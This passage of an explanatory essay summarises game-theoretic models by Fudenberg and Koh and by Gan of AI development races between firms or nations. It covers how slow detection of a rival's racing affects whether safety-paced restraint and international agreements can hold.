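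Fudenberg and Koh study the time limit directly in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all profits. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that discovers its rival has stopped pacing itself to safety research starts racing too. The analysis is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China.

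Their formulas give a longest delay at which restraint still holds. Take one of their numerical examples, in which safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and set the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, at a constant 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety research. The unit of time is arbitrary, but in one unit a firm racing at full speed multiplies its own profit by about seven, if its rival stands still. On a common scale, pacing is worth 0.400 and secretly racing is worth

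0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4D)

where D is the delay. With no delay, racing is worth only 0.345. The two are equal at a delay of 0.61, and a slower monitoring system can't sustain restraint.

| Hazard when AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | none is short enough |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any delay |

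The reward matters as much as the hazard. If a firm's own progress raised its profit 10 percent faster, the longest delay at a hazard of 0.9 would drop from 0.61 to 0.36. If it raised profit 40 percent faster, even instant detection would fail.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, greater danger makes slow detection more tolerable, whereas in Gan's model it can make deterrence impossible. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about a lone cheater. In the first, the hazard depends only on the most advanced firm, so one firm racing alone is as dangerous as two, and the cheater bears the full risk. In Gan's example, a race is twice as dangerous as a lone breakout, so greater danger can discourage the response more than it discourages the breakout. It is hard to know which assumption is closer to the truth. A secret project might move more cautiously with no visible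 competitor, or it might cut corners because it has few chips and fears discovery.

Detection also has to be faster when the two countries are more alike. If the follower in Gan's main example had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind in capability, it would catch a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could start, but it would not last long because the catch-up time falls to 2.4 months after a year. Between countries with equal capability, an agreement can start only if a cheater needs a lead of at least 6.9 months for a decisive advantage. If the necessary lead is a year, Gan finds that cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

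Slow detection can also keep a state racing when it doubts that its rival would ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, each of which can permanently stop development but learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If they learn this slowly enough, racing forever is an equilibrium even though it makes disaster certain, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind while the risk of disaster continued.

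The paper adds the possibility that a rival never stops, much like a committed violator. If each firm thinks this is likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms would in fact have been willing to stop. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Here, somewhat faster detection can do harm because it makes it practical for a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Much faster detection solves this problem by making it safe to stop first.
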